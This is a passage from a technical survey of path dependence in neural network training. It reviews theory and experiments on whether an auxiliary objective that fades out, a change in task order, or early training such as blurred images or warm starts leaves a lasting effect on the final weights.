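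### When the target has a single minimum

History is forgotten completely if the target has what Cabot calls a strong minimum. This means that there is a point a and a positive number α such that

L_target(w) ≥ L_target(a) + α‖w − a‖²

for every w, so the loss rises at least as fast as a parabola in every direction. If λ also fades slowly relative to its own size (formally, λ′/λ tends to zero), then the distance from w to a shrinks at least in proportion to λ(t). The target pulls the weights towards a with a force that grows with the distance, while the auxiliary push is at most a constant times λ. The two balance at a distance proportional to λ.

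Cabot shows that this rate can't be improved in general. With a single weight w, a target loss of ½(w − a)² and an auxiliary loss of ½(w − b)², the error is eventually very close to (b − a)·λ(t). If λ fades exponentially, the condition on λ′/λ fails. The run still converges to a, but its speed may then be limited by how fast it would converge on the target loss alone. Once λ reaches zero, the remaining error shrinks exponentially.

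In this case, a convex hybrid run meets the strictest standard of sameness because it ends with the same weights as the fixed-objective run, whatever the starting point, auxiliary loss or fading schedule. It also satisfies the third of the five premises behind the HCH claim, a unique minimiser, in the most literal sense.

How long this takes depends on the direction in which the target loss is flattest. Go back to the original example and add a second training input, (1, −1), with label 0, counting one hundredth as much as the first. Now (1, 1) is the only minimiser, and Cabot's theorem guarantees that every run ends there. With λ = 1/(1 + t), the difference between the weights is

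u(t) = 150·(1 − e^(−0.02t))/(1 + t)

The auxiliary loss first drives u up to about 2.5 at around t = 10. It is still 1.28 at t = 100 and 0.15 at t = 1,000. The error is of order λ, as expected, but the constant factor is 150. Training on the target alone would bring the sum of the weights 99% of the way to its final value by t = 2.3.

In practice, the distinction between one minimiser and many is less sharp than the theorems suggest. A pattern that appears rarely in the target data determines the weights in principle, but a training run of ordinary length may end long before the weights converge. Until then, the model behaves on that pattern much as if the target objective did not constrain it.

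### Regression tasks in turn

Other theoretical results cover training on one dataset after another instead of on a mixture. This is sequential training if each dataset appears once, and a crude form of replay if the datasets repeat. Researchers in continual learning study it to understand forgetting, the loss of performance on earlier tasks after training on later ones.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, studied linear models with more weights than any one task can determine. They assumed that at least one setting of the weights solves all the tasks. Each task has a flat set of perfect solutions, like the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. Gradient descent only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so training on a task to convergence projects the current weights onto that task's solution set, moving them to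 the nearest point in it.

Task A, the familiar one, has input (1, 1) and label 2, and task B has input (1, 0) and label 3. Starting from (0, 0), training on A and then B moves the weights to (1, 1) and then (3, 1). Training on B and then A moves them to (3, 0) and then (2.5, −0.5). Each run fits its last task perfectly and gets the other one wrong. The result of one pass depends on order because the second projection ignores the first task's constraint.

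If the tasks keep alternating, the order stops mattering because both runs converge to (3, −1), the only point that solves both tasks. The run that began with A reaches (3, 1), (3, 0), (3, −0.5) and (3, −0.75) after successive rounds of training on B, halving its distance to (3, −1) each time.

When many points solve all the tasks, repetition removes the effect of order but not of the starting point. *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method* (Yu and Diakonikolas, 2026) studies the same procedure for tasks with one example each, where it is a 1937 method for solving systems of linear equations. The paper restates an earlier result that cyclic projection converges to the joint solution nearest the starting weights. Its new bounds on the speed of convergence depend on the order of the equations and how strongly they correlate. If all the inputs are at right angles, one cycle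 is enough to reach the solution.

The starting point survives because no projection moves the weights in a direction perpendicular to every training input. If the model had a third weight, and every input in both tasks had a zero in that position, cycling through A and B would never change that weight's initial value, which could have come from an earlier training phase on something else.

Repetition can be slow to reach the joint solution, even when the losses are very low. For two tasks, the bound on the squared distance to the joint solution is multiplied by cos²θ with each task visited, where θ is the smallest non-zero angle between the tasks. If that angle is 1°, as much as 97% of the squared distance can remain after 100 visits. Yet forgetting is then at most 0.00015 on a scale where 1 is the maximum, because the tasks are so alike that a solution to one nearly solves the other. Evron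 and colleagues measure forgetting as the average loss on the tasks visited so far. Two models can therefore both have very low loss on the training tasks while their weights remain far apart, and their outputs will differ on inputs that point in the direction where the weights differ.

This is why Evron and colleagues could bound forgetting without knowing anything about the tasks, although no such bound is possible for the distance to the joint solution. For T tasks in a repeating cycle, with k visits in total and d weights in the model, the worst-case forgetting is at most

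T²·min{1/√k, d/k}

It can also be as large as about T²/(65k), so some dependence on the number of tasks is unavoidable.

Without repetition, no comparable guarantee holds for an arbitrary task order. Evron and colleagues construct sequences in which a single pass erases almost everything the model learned from earlier tasks. In these sequences, consecutive tasks are nearly alike, so the model makes little progress towards the joint solution, and the last task is almost at right angles to most of the earlier ones. With only two tasks and one pass, forgetting is worst at intermediate angles, such as the 45° between A and B. It vanishes when each direction in one task is either shared with the other task or at right angles to it.

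Random task orders carry much less risk of forgetting. Evron and colleagues bounded the expected forgetting under random orders by a multiple of d/k, which is uninformative for a model with billions of weights. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound of order 1/k^(1/4) that doesn't depend on the number of weights. It shows that training a task to convergence is equivalent to one large step of stochastic gradient descent on a modified loss, so forgetting can be studied by analyzing the last step of that algorithm. The paper also proves that random order helps even when no task repeats, with forgetting at most of order 1/T^(1/4) after one random pass through T tasks.

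*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Attia, Schliserman and colleagues, 2025) then lowered the bound to 1/√k. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (Levinstein, Attia and colleagues, 2025) reached 1/k, the best possible worst-case rate, by adding a regulariser that gets stronger over the sequence. Dereziński and Dong (2026) proved the same rate for plain training. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) then gave a simpler proof, which bounds forgetting by 10/k times the squared distance from the starting point to a joint solution.

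For path dependence, these results are encouraging about loss but cover little else. They also rely on long sequences. A language model that goes through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning makes one pass over two tasks in a fixed order, so k is 2 and the bounds are nearly vacuous. The results further assume that the tasks have a common solution. If one task requires w = 0 and another requires w = 1 for the same input, training on each to convergence ends at the solution to whichever came last. The same problem comes up again with SFT and DPO.

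### Classification tasks in turn

Classification gives the most optimistic result in the convex theory. Labels are +1 or −1, and an example's margin is its label multiplied by the model's output, so a positive margin means a correct answer. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. If some linear model classifies every example correctly, the data are separable, and scaling up that model's weights always lowers the loss further. The loss therefore has no minimiser, so Cabot's theorems don't apply.

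Jung, Cho and Yun (2025), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, trained on several such tasks in turn, taking a fixed number of gradient steps on each. They assumed that one model can classify all the tasks correctly, that the learning rate is small enough, and that the data satisfy a mild technical condition. If the tasks come in a repeating cycle, the weights after t stages are

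w(t) = ln(t)·ŵ + a bounded remainder

where ŵ is the joint maximum-margin solution, the smallest weights that give every example in every task a margin of at least 1. If each stage draws its task at random, the same holds with probability 1. As t grows the first term dominates, so the direction of w approaches that of ŵ from any starting point.

This happens because an example with a large margin m has a gradient of roughly e^(−m). As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins contribute nearly all of the gradient. These examples determine ŵ, whichever task they belong to, as long as training keeps returning to each task. The starting weights affect only the bounded remainder, which becomes negligible relative to the term that grows without bound.

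This is stronger than the regression result, where the model keeps its starting point in every direction the data don't constrain. It is also a little surprising, because training on either task alone would move the model towards that task's maximum-margin direction. Jung and colleagues give an example with two tasks where the joint direction isn't a combination of the two individual ones.

The result depends on limited training at each stage. Training each task to convergence with a very weak penalty for moving away from the previous weights also produces a model that solves all the tasks, but that model may not be the maximum-margin one. So the amount of training per visit can change the endpoint even when the tasks and their order are the same.

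If no linear model can classify all the data correctly, the joint logistic loss has a single minimiser under Jung and colleagues' assumptions. Cyclic training converges to it if the learning rate is small enough for the planned number of cycles. The influence of the starting point then fades exponentially, though very slowly when the data are close to separable.

The separable theorem holds from any starting point, so it applies to a scheme that fades out an auxiliary loss. The auxiliary phase only determines where the target-only phase starts. If the target-only phase trains a linear classifier on separable data for long enough, the direction of the weights will be the same as if the auxiliary phase had never happened.

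But ln(t) grows very slowly. The two-weight example becomes a classification problem if we give the input (1, 1) the label +1, which makes ŵ = (½, ½). One run starts at (0, 0) and trains only on this target. A second run trains on the original auxiliary loss until it reaches (3, 0), and then on the target. After a million units of time, both have a loss of about 0.0000005. On the new input (1, −1.2), the first run outputs −1.45, a 19% probability of the label +1, while the second outputs 1.85, a probability of 86%.

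The theorem implies that they will eventually agree. The second run's output falls by 0.1 each time ln(t) rises by 1, so it changes sign at around t = 10¹⁴. On the input (1, −1), which is exactly perpendicular to ŵ, the outputs stay at 0 and 3 forever, even though the two weight vectors converge in direction.

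## Theory for non-convex losses: why the order of updates changes the result

When both losses are convex, a run that fades out its auxiliary objective still ends at a minimiser of the target, so the only open question is which one. Neural network losses are non-convex, and their minima can lie in separate basins at different heights. An auxiliary objective can therefore change both which basin a run ends in and where in that basin it stops. No theorem covers this case as completely as Cabot's covers the convex one. The available theory explains what happens when the order of two small updates is reversed, and estimates how long noise and weight decay take to remove an existing difference.

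### Two gradient steps in either order

Suppose a network takes one gradient step on a loss L_A and then one on a loss L_B. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients at the starting weights θ. Let H_A and H_B be the Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes as the weights move.

The first step leads to θ − ηg_A. The second step uses B's gradient at this new point. By Taylor expansion, that gradient is

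g_B − ηH_B g_A + O(η²)

so the two steps together end at

θ_AB = θ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A + O(η³)

Taking the steps in the opposite order gives the same expression with A and B exchanged. Subtracting one from the other leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA = η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B) + O(η³)

The terms of order η cancel because both update sequences use each gradient once. The expression in brackets is the Lie bracket of the two gradient flows, a standard measure in differential geometry of how far two flows are from commuting. It is zero if a step on either loss does not change the other's gradient, or if the two changes are equal.

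Take L_A = ½x² and L_B = ½(x − 1)², starting from x = 0 with η = 0.1. If the step on A comes first, it leaves x unchanged, because x = 0 already minimises L_A, and the step on B then moves x to 0.10. In the other order, the step on B moves x to 0.10 and the step on A moves it back to 0.09. The bracket is 1·0 − 1·(−1) = 1, so the formula predicts a gap of 0.01, which is exact here.

Both of these losses are convex, so order effects can occur without non-convexity. They don't always last. In the two-weight model of the previous section, with the target as A and the original auxiliary loss as B, the bracket is (1, 1) everywhere. Swapping two steps therefore changes only the sum of the weights, and later training on the target resets that sum to 2. In the variant where errors in w₁ count four times as much, the bracket also has a component along the line of target minimisers whenever the sum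 isn't yet 2. Training on the target alone never removes a difference along that line.

Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning from a backward error analysis*, looked for a smooth flow through the points that two successive gradient steps reach. To leading order, this flow descends L_A + L_B plus a small penalty on the steepness of each loss, which favours flat regions. The bracket adds a push, proportional to the learning rate, that can counteract this penalty. Dherin conjectured that the push is linked to catastrophic forgetting of earlier tasks, but ran no experiments.

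### When only the totals would matter

Two flows commute if following one and then the other, each for any length of time, gives the same result in either order. *Commute Your Domains* (Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya, 2025) points out that if the gradient flows of all the losses commuted, the endpoint would depend only on the total weight given to each loss, not on when the run applied it.

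If the flows of the two losses commuted, the endpoint of the schedule L_target + λ(t)·L_aux would depend only on the length of the run and the total auxiliary weight Λ. A linear fade, a step schedule and a sequential run with the same totals would all end at the same weights. Those weights could still differ from the ones the fixed-objective run reaches. For instance, if the two losses act on separate weights, their flows commute, but the auxiliary loss's weights stay wherever it pushed them.

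In practice the flows don't commute, and Rukhovich and colleagues cite catastrophic forgetting as evidence. Their main theorem is the continuous version of the two-step calculation. If training runs for time t₁ on one loss and t₂ on another, the results of the two orders differ by t₁t₂ times the bracket, plus smaller terms. At a fixed learning rate, 100 steps on each loss therefore produce a gap about 10,000 times as large as one step on each, as long as the approximation holds.

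They use this to ask when a schedule could be improved without changing each loss's total share of training. Let each loss have a share of the training mixture at time t, with the shares adding up to 1, and let L be the loss that matters in the end. Suppose a small share δ is moved from loss j to loss i for a short time ε, and the same amount is moved the other way for the next ε. The totals stay the same, but L changes by an amount proportional to δε²P, where P is the Lie bracket between L_i − L_j and the current mixture, projected onto the gradient of L.

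If P isn't zero, either this swap or its mirror image lowers L. Both swaps are possible as long as both losses have a positive share. So wherever P is non-zero, a locally optimal schedule, one that no small swap can improve, must give one of the two losses a share of zero. With only two losses, such a schedule trains purely on one or the other there, and the sign of P determines which way it may switch.

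A smooth fade keeps both losses in the mixture throughout, so some rearrangement of the same training would usually reach a lower target loss, though it isn't easy to say which. The condition can show that a schedule can be improved, but as Rukhovich and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't give an algorithm for finding the best one. It also assumes exact gradients and plain gradient descent.

### English and Russian in either order

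Rukhovich and colleagues first tested the theory on pairs of random quadratic losses in 100 dimensions. The agreement between predicted and actual changes in loss, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.997 for the shortest detours and about 0.77 for detours a hundred times as long.

They then trained a small GPT-2 language model on English and Russian text. The main run drew half its text from each language throughout. At steps 2,000, 8,000, 14,000 and 20,000, they branched off pairs of runs. One run in each pair trained for 4,000 steps with a larger share of English and then 4,000 with a correspondingly larger share of Russian, while the other used the reverse order. The shifts were 15, 30 or 45 percentage points. At the end of a branch, both runs had trained on exactly the same amount of each language as the main run.

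Even so, the losses differed. The table gives each branch's loss minus that of the main run, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Branch starts at step | Ends on more Russian: English loss | Ends on more Russian: Russian loss | Ends on more English: English loss | Ends on more English: Russian loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | +0.035 | −0.029 | −0.019 | +0.029 |
| 8,000 | +0.013 | −0.021 | −0.020 | +0.018 |
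| 14,000 | +0.017 | −0.015 | −0.007 | +0.017 |
| 20,000 | +0.013 | −0.008 | −0.004 | +0.005 |

(The paper's own table labels the two orders the opposite way from its text. The assignment here follows the text, which twice describes the language with the larger share at the end as the one that benefits.)

These numbers are small but not trivial. Between the first two branches, the English loss in the main run fell by 0.12 over 6,000 steps. At that rate, ordinary training would take a little under 2,000 steps to make up the English penalty of 0.035. Large shifts early in training did more harm than good, while later ones mostly improved one language and worsened the other.

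To compare this with the theory, Rukhovich and colleagues estimated P at each branching point. They used products of the Hessian and a vector, each of which takes only about twice as much computation as a gradient, because the full Hessian would be far too large to compute. The predicted direction was right for both languages at three of the four points. At step 8,000, the theory predicted that ending on Russian would slightly help English, but it hurt. The predicted sizes were also unreliable. The English penalty was larger for the branch at step 14,000 than for the one at step 20,000, but the predicted penalty was less than a third as large.

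Some mismatch is unsurprising, because the model trained on noisy gradients with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's steps. The detour was also not small, at 8,000 steps in a run of at most 28,000.

In a second set of runs, 90% of the text was English and 10% was Russian, and the predicted directions were right at all four points. Ending on a larger share of Russian lowered the Russian loss by 0.020 to 0.039 while raising the English loss by less than 0.004. This is useful for anyone training on a scarce language, since moving its data towards the end barely raises the loss on the other language.

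The experiment clearly shows that equal totals can lead to different endpoints. It is weaker evidence of path dependence in the strict sense, because the two orders finished on different mixtures. A stricter test would end every branch with the same stretch of balanced text and check whether the differences persist.

### How far ahead the bracket can predict

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, used the bracket to predict which order of training on datasets A and B would give the lower loss on a third dataset, before running either order. The sign of the bracket's projection onto the third dataset's gradient gives the prediction.

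When a 1.5-billion-parameter model took one step on each dataset, the prediction was right in 98.1% of 480 supervised fine-tuning trials and 98.9% of 356 DPO trials. With 20 steps on each dataset, the same initial prediction was right only 73.1% and 72.2% of the time. In 1,020 trials of next-token training on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy was 93.0% at one step per dataset, 81.5% at 20 and 65.3% at 50, compared with 50% for guessing.

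Sweeney tested the prediction under favourable conditions, with learning rates at which the approximation should hold. In the language models, he mostly trained only one or two per cent of the weights, all in the last layer. The main tests used plain gradient descent. With AdamW, a widely used version of Adam that includes weight decay, the same prediction was right only 57.1% of the time at 20 steps. Real training phases last for thousands of steps, so a bracket computed at the start can't be expected to predict where a fade will end.

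Optimiser memory also changes the size of the order effect. With momentum, each update uses a running average of past gradients, so a gradient's influence is spread over several steps. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, shows that by the end of a window of K steps, the gradient at position r has delivered a fraction 1 − β^(K−r+1) of its effect, where β sets the length of the average. Moving a gradient later therefore reduces its contribution by that point, and two orders differ by an amount of order η, compared with η² for plain gradient descent. In experiments, the variance across orderings grew roughly as η² for momentum and AdamW and as η⁴ for plain gradient descent, as predicted.

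Much of that difference is temporary. With β = 0.9, the last gradient in the window has had only 10% of its effect when the window closes, but 99.5% after another 50 steps. A target-only phase of ordinary length would therefore remove nearly all of momentum's first-order effect. But AdamW also divides each weight's step by a running average of its past gradient sizes, and later steps don't automatically correct for that.

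The effect can still matter when comparing runs. Sweeney fine-tuned a Llama model on two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 random data orders for each. Comparing one run of each mixture would have given the opposite result to the average between 16.5% and 43.7% of the time, depending on the learning rate.

In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (November 2026), Kwapong tested Dherin's conjecture over full training runs. Small networks learned to tell apart two classes of image and then another two, such as the digits 0 and 1 followed by 2 and 3. Kwapong measured the bracket during the first 20 steps on the second task and checked how well it ranked the runs by how much of the first task they had forgotten after 370 to 470 steps. Kwapong computed the bracket from a stored summary of the first task, without its data, and compared it with the penalty from elastic weight consolidation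 (EWC), a standard method that measures how far the weights important to the first task have moved.

| Rank correlation with forgetting | MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10, well learned | CIFAR-10, half learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow forgetting: bracket | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.76 | −0.12 |
| Slow forgetting: EWC penalty | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Fast forgetting: bracket | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
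| Fast forgetting: EWC penalty | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.47 |

When each task had its own outputs, forgetting was slow, and a measurement from the first 5% of training predicted the ranking of the final outcomes well, provided the network had learned the old task properly. When the tasks shared outputs, forgetting was fast, and the weights soon moved so far that the stored summary no longer described the old task. The network that had only half learned the old task, with about 78% accuracy, still had a large gradient on it. Much of the damage from the new training therefore came through that gradient, an effect the bracket largely misses.

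These results partly support the conjecture. The bracket predicted slow forgetting well, but that forgetting was only about 1% of accuracy. One half of the bracket, H_A g_B, predicted forgetting about as well as the whole, which suggests that the useful information was the old task's curvature in the direction of the new gradient rather than the failure to commute as such. The bracket did not reliably predict how far apart the two orders' final weights were, with correlations in the slow case of 0.66, −0.06 and 0.54 on the well-learned tasks. In sequences of five tasks, its predictions got worse on two of the three datasets as the summaries got older.

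The range is limited partly because the bracket itself changes during training. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, measured the gap between the results of taking gradient steps in two different orders, using small transformers learning arithmetic modulo 97. These models first memorise their training examples and only much later learn to answer new ones. The gap, adjusted for step size, grew 10-fold to 1,000-fold, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before the models generalised.

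The measurable effect of a particular swap may also fade with further training. In *Commutator Memory* (2026), Sweeney trained language models on two datasets in both orders, with one step on each. Projecting the difference between the two resulting models onto the bracket identified which order each had followed in 92% of cases. In a follow-up on a 4-billion-parameter model, Sweeney then trained both versions on identical batches from a third dataset. Among the runs whose difference initially pointed along the bracket, the median projection fell to 27% of its original size after four updates, 14% after eight and 7% after sixteen. The models might still have differed in other directions, which this projection does not measure.

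### How a temporary push becomes permanent

If local differences tend to fade, lasting ones need another explanation. A single weight x with two equally good values is enough to provide it. Let the target loss be (x² − 1)², which has minima at −1 and +1 and a barrier of height 1 between them at x = 0. Let the auxiliary loss be −x, which pushes to the right with strength h(t). The combined loss is

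(x² − 1)² − h(t)·x

Suppose a run has already settled at −1. The bracket has magnitude 8 there, so swapping the order of a small step on the target and one on the auxiliary shifts x by 8η². Further training on the target returns x to −1 whichever step came first, so their order does not affect the final result.

A sustained push, however, can move the run permanently to the other minimum. The combined loss is level where 4x³ − 4x = h. For negative x, the left side of this equation peaks at 8/(3√3) ≈ 1.54, when x = −1/√3. If h is held above this value, the left minimum no longer exists and the run rolls all the way to the right. When h later fades to zero, the run settles at +1. The fixed-objective run is still at −1, where the target loss is exactly the same.

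With a weaker push, the left minimum moves but does not disappear. At h = 1.5, the run stops near −0.65 and returns to −1 as h fades, however long the push lasts. Holding h at 1.5 for 1,000 units of time, a total auxiliary weight of 1,500, does not change the endpoint, whereas holding it at 2 for 1.5 units, a total of 3, changes it permanently.

Most schedules here have no lasting effect and a few have a large one, whereas in the convex example every bit of auxiliary weight moved the endpoint a little. A push that is strong enough must also last until the run reaches the barrier. At h = 2, moving from −1 to 0 takes about 1.24 units of time, so if the push stops abruptly after one unit, the run is still on the left and slides back.

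The timing of a push also matters. If the run hasn't settled and is still at x = −0.1, just left of the barrier, any steady push above about 0.4 sends it to the right. Once it has settled, that takes a push of 1.54. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that small alterations matter most early in training.

A push into another basin can help. If the right-hand minimum were lower, the auxiliary objective would have led the run to a better solution, which is often why people add one. But a hybrid scheme that works this way doesn't end where its target method would.

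### Noise, drift and weight decay

Real training has features that the double well lacks, and some of them remove the result's dependence on the order of updates. The most obvious is gradient noise, since an unlikely series of random batches can carry the weights over a barrier between minima.

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, estimate how long this takes. If each coordinate of the gradient has independent Gaussian noise of variance σ², the number of steps needed to cross a barrier of height Δ grows roughly as

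exp(2Δ/(ησ²))

They ran 500 simulations at each learning rate on a function of two variables with three minima, and the times grew exponentially in 1/η, as predicted. The largest obstacle dominates the total time, even if the run meets it only after falling into a wrong basin.

In the double well, Δ is 1. With σ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate is e²⁰, or about 500 million steps. Halving the learning rate squares this estimate, to about 2 × 10¹⁷ steps. Noise can therefore erase the choice of basin in a reasonable time only if the barriers are low compared with ησ². Training runs also commonly lower the learning rate towards the end, when the auxiliary objective has faded out and the target is supposed to take over.

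After enough crossings, a run from either side would be equally likely to be in either well, so even complete erasure would not reliably return the run to −1. The scheduled and fixed-objective runs would then have the same distribution of endpoints, although any particular pair could still end up on opposite sides.

Noise has an effect much sooner when the weights don't have to cross a barrier. Large networks often have curves or surfaces of minima, and noise can move the weights along them while the loss stays close to its minimum. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) divides training at a small learning rate η into two phases. The weights take on the order of 1/η steps to reach the set of minima, then drift along it over a period on the order of 1/η² steps. With η = 0.001, that suggests thousands of steps to reach low loss and millions for the drift to erase the effect of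 where the weights first reached the set, although the constants depend on the problem.

In some directions, the weights don't drift. In the two-weight model, every target gradient is a multiple of (1, 1), even with label noise, so this noise can't move the weights along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. Drift can erase the auxiliary objective's effect only if the noise or the shape of the loss acts in the directions in which that objective moved the weights.

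Weight decay acts on every weight, so it also affects the directions that the target does not change. At each step it multiplies the weights by 1 − ηκ, where κ is the strength of the decay. In the two-weight model, the only such direction is the difference between the weights. Decay shrinks this difference, so the influence of the auxiliary objective falls by a factor of e about every 1/(ηκ) steps. In effect, decay adds a small penalty to the target that gives it a single minimiser.

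Whether this is fast enough depends on the settings. With η = 0.1 and κ = 0.0005, 1/(ηκ) is 20,000 steps. With a fine-tuning learning rate of η = 0.00001 and κ = 0.1, it is a million steps, and the 5,000 imitation-only steps in the opening example would remove only 0.5% of the difference.

Ordinary weight decay does little to merge separate basins. Adding ½κx² to the double well moves its minima to ±√(1 − κ/4), or ±0.987 when κ is 0.1. The two wells merge only when κ reaches 4, and by then the decay term dominates the target objective.

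Decay and noise have a stronger effect together, at least in networks with normalisation layers. These layers rescale the signals passing through them, so the network's output depends on the direction of the weights just before them but not on their length. The length still controls how far each step turns the weights. *Spherical Motion Dynamics* (2020) proves that, under assumptions about the gradients, the length approaches an equilibrium set by the learning rate, the decay and the size of the gradients. The initial length's contribution to the mean squared error around this equilibrium shrinks like (1 − 4ηκ)^T over T steps, leaving a remainder due to noise.

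*Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020) goes further and conjectures that the distribution of the network's outputs also barely depends on the starting weights after about 1/(ηκ) steps. If two groups of runs start from different distributions of weights and train with the same settings for that long, their outputs on any given input should have nearly the same distribution. The two distributions should remain close even if both groups later change their learning rate in the same way.

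For a faded objective, this would nearly guarantee that history doesn't matter. The auxiliary phase would only set the starting weights, and a long enough target-only phase would remove its influence on the outputs for both old and new inputs.

*Fast Mixing of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Normalization and Weight Decay* (Li, Wang and Yu, 2022) proved the conjecture for networks whose output doesn't depend on the scale of their weights, provided that the noise acts in every direction and the minimisers form a single connected, smooth and bounded surface. The second condition rules out losses like the double well, so the proof doesn't cover the most durable kind of path dependence.

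*Fast Equilibrium of SGD in Generic Situations* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2024) dropped the requirement that the minimisers be connected. To do so, it had to show that, with probability close to 1, a run stays in the basin where it started, even for exponentially many steps. Noise and weight decay can therefore remove the effect of a run's starting position within a basin fairly quickly without changing which basin the run is in. If the auxiliary objective causes the target-only phase to start in a different basin, running that phase for longer is unlikely to move the run out of it.

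## Controlled experiments with an early objective that is later removed

The theory shows how an early objective could permanently change a network, but not how often this happens. Researchers have tested this by changing the loss or the data for the first part of a run, training on the target objective for the rest, and comparing the result with a run on the target alone. Most of these experiments use small image classifiers and measure only test accuracy, which is accuracy on new images of the same kind. Two models with the same test accuracy can still behave differently on other inputs. But if both fit the training data perfectly and their test accuracy differs, the two runs must have produced different models.

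### Regularisation for part of a run

In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) trained two convolutional image classifiers, ResNet-18 and All-CNN, on small photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). In one set of runs, they switched weight decay off partway through. The weight penalty is the auxiliary objective here, and it follows a step schedule. The fixed-objective run never has the penalty.

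All these runs reached essentially zero training loss. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, applying weight decay only during the first 100 epochs gave a test error of about 5%, the same as joint training with weight decay throughout, even though the run finished on the unpenalised loss. Applying it for only the first 50 epochs added 1.92 percentage points of accuracy to the fixed-objective run. The gain was smaller when the 50 epochs started later, at 1.39 points for a start at epoch 25 and 0.24 for a start at epoch 50.

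The reverse experiment trains without the penalty at first, then switches to the penalised loss, which is the target objective. Delaying the penalty by 50 epochs raised the test error from 5% to 7%, even though the delayed run then trained for 150 epochs on the same objective as the run without a delay.

The weights kept moving after each switch, so the runs weren't stuck. When weight decay stopped at epoch 25 or 50, the run ended in a different region of weight space from the others. Runs where it stopped at epoch 75 or later ended at different points in the same region. Timing mattered less for training on randomly cropped and flipped images, and all of those runs ended near one another.

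The learning rate schedule offers another possible explanation. The rate fell by 3% per epoch, so the first 50 epochs contained 78% of the run's total learning rate and the last 100 contained less than 5%. A penalty introduced late therefore can't move the weights far. Golatkar and colleagues got similar results with a learning rate that dropped tenfold every 60 epochs, but that schedule puts even more of the total at the start. Runs with a constant learning rate could have separated the two explanations, but their test error was almost twice the usual level and the result was inconclusive.

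### Blurred images first, sharp images afterwards

An early objective can also do harm. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) based their experiment on research on animals, in which early cataracts can permanently damage sight. They trained All-CNN on CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 8×8 pixels and enlarged back to 32×32, which destroys fine detail. After a varying number of epochs, they switched to the original sharp images and trained for 160 more. The comparison run trained only on the sharp images, for 160 epochs.

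If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final test error was up to three times as high. A 40-epoch period of blur did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, and had little or no effect late in training. The damage was worse in networks with more layers.

The kind of early training also mattered. Upside-down images and shuffled labels caused no lasting harm, while pure noise caused some, but less than blur. Achille and colleagues suggest that noise contains nothing to learn about real images, whereas a network trained on blurred images wrongly learns that fine detail doesn't exist. If so, an auxiliary objective that resembles the target but is misleading about part of it may do more lasting damage than an irrelevant one.

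The damage also grew smoothly with the length of the blur. In the double well of the previous section, a temporary push either moved the run to the other minimum permanently or had no lasting effect. Achille and colleagues point out that a single bad attractor would produce a similar all-or-nothing pattern, so their networks must have been able to settle in many intermediate states.

To see what had changed inside the networks, the researchers measured Fisher information, which indicates how much a small change in the weights alters the output. Networks trained normally relied mostly on their middle layers. After 100 epochs of training on blurred images, networks relied on their top layers instead, and later training on sharp images barely changed this. When the blur ended sooner, the layers partly reorganised.

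*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) also found that blurring one of a network's two inputs at the start of training left a lasting impairment, even after 180 more epochs. The impairment was larger in deeper networks. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) then showed that critical periods don't require non-linear units. Linear units can't saturate, so saturation can't be the only cause of critical periods.

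A small example shows how depth alone could do it. Two sensors report the same signal, which has variance 1, and each adds independent noise of variance 0.1. The model estimates the signal as p₁x₁ + p₂x₂. The best solution uses both sensors equally, with p₁ = p₂ ≈ 0.48. Suppose, however, that sensor 2 is dead at first. Training then settles at p₁ ≈ 0.91 and leaves p₂ at its starting value, say 0.0001. Once sensor 2 works, p₂ grows at the rate

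p₂′ = k·p₂^(2 − 2/k)·g

Here p₂ is the product of k equal weights, one per layer, and g is how strongly the loss pushes p₂ upwards. Sensor 1 already explains most of the signal, so g is only 0.09, compared with 1 at the start of a fresh run. With one layer, p₂ reaches half its final value after about 6 units of time. With two layers it takes about 48, and with three about 227. A fresh three-layer run with both sensors working takes about 20.

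The first sensor leaves little gradient for the second, which in a deep network has hardly any weight to amplify it. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* lists early features that "kill gradients" among the possible causes of path dependence. In principle, the network in the example can recover, because the target has a single best p₁ and p₂ and training eventually finds them. But a run of ordinary length could easily end with the second sensor still unused, and the network would then do well only until the first sensor failed.

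### Warm starts that fit but generalise worse

Early training can hurt even when its data come from the same source as the later data. Ash and Adams (2019) found this in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*. They trained some networks to convergence on a random half of a dataset and then on all of it, and compared them with networks trained on all of it from a fresh start.

The table gives test accuracy with the Adam optimiser, first for a fresh start and then for a warm start. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

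| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
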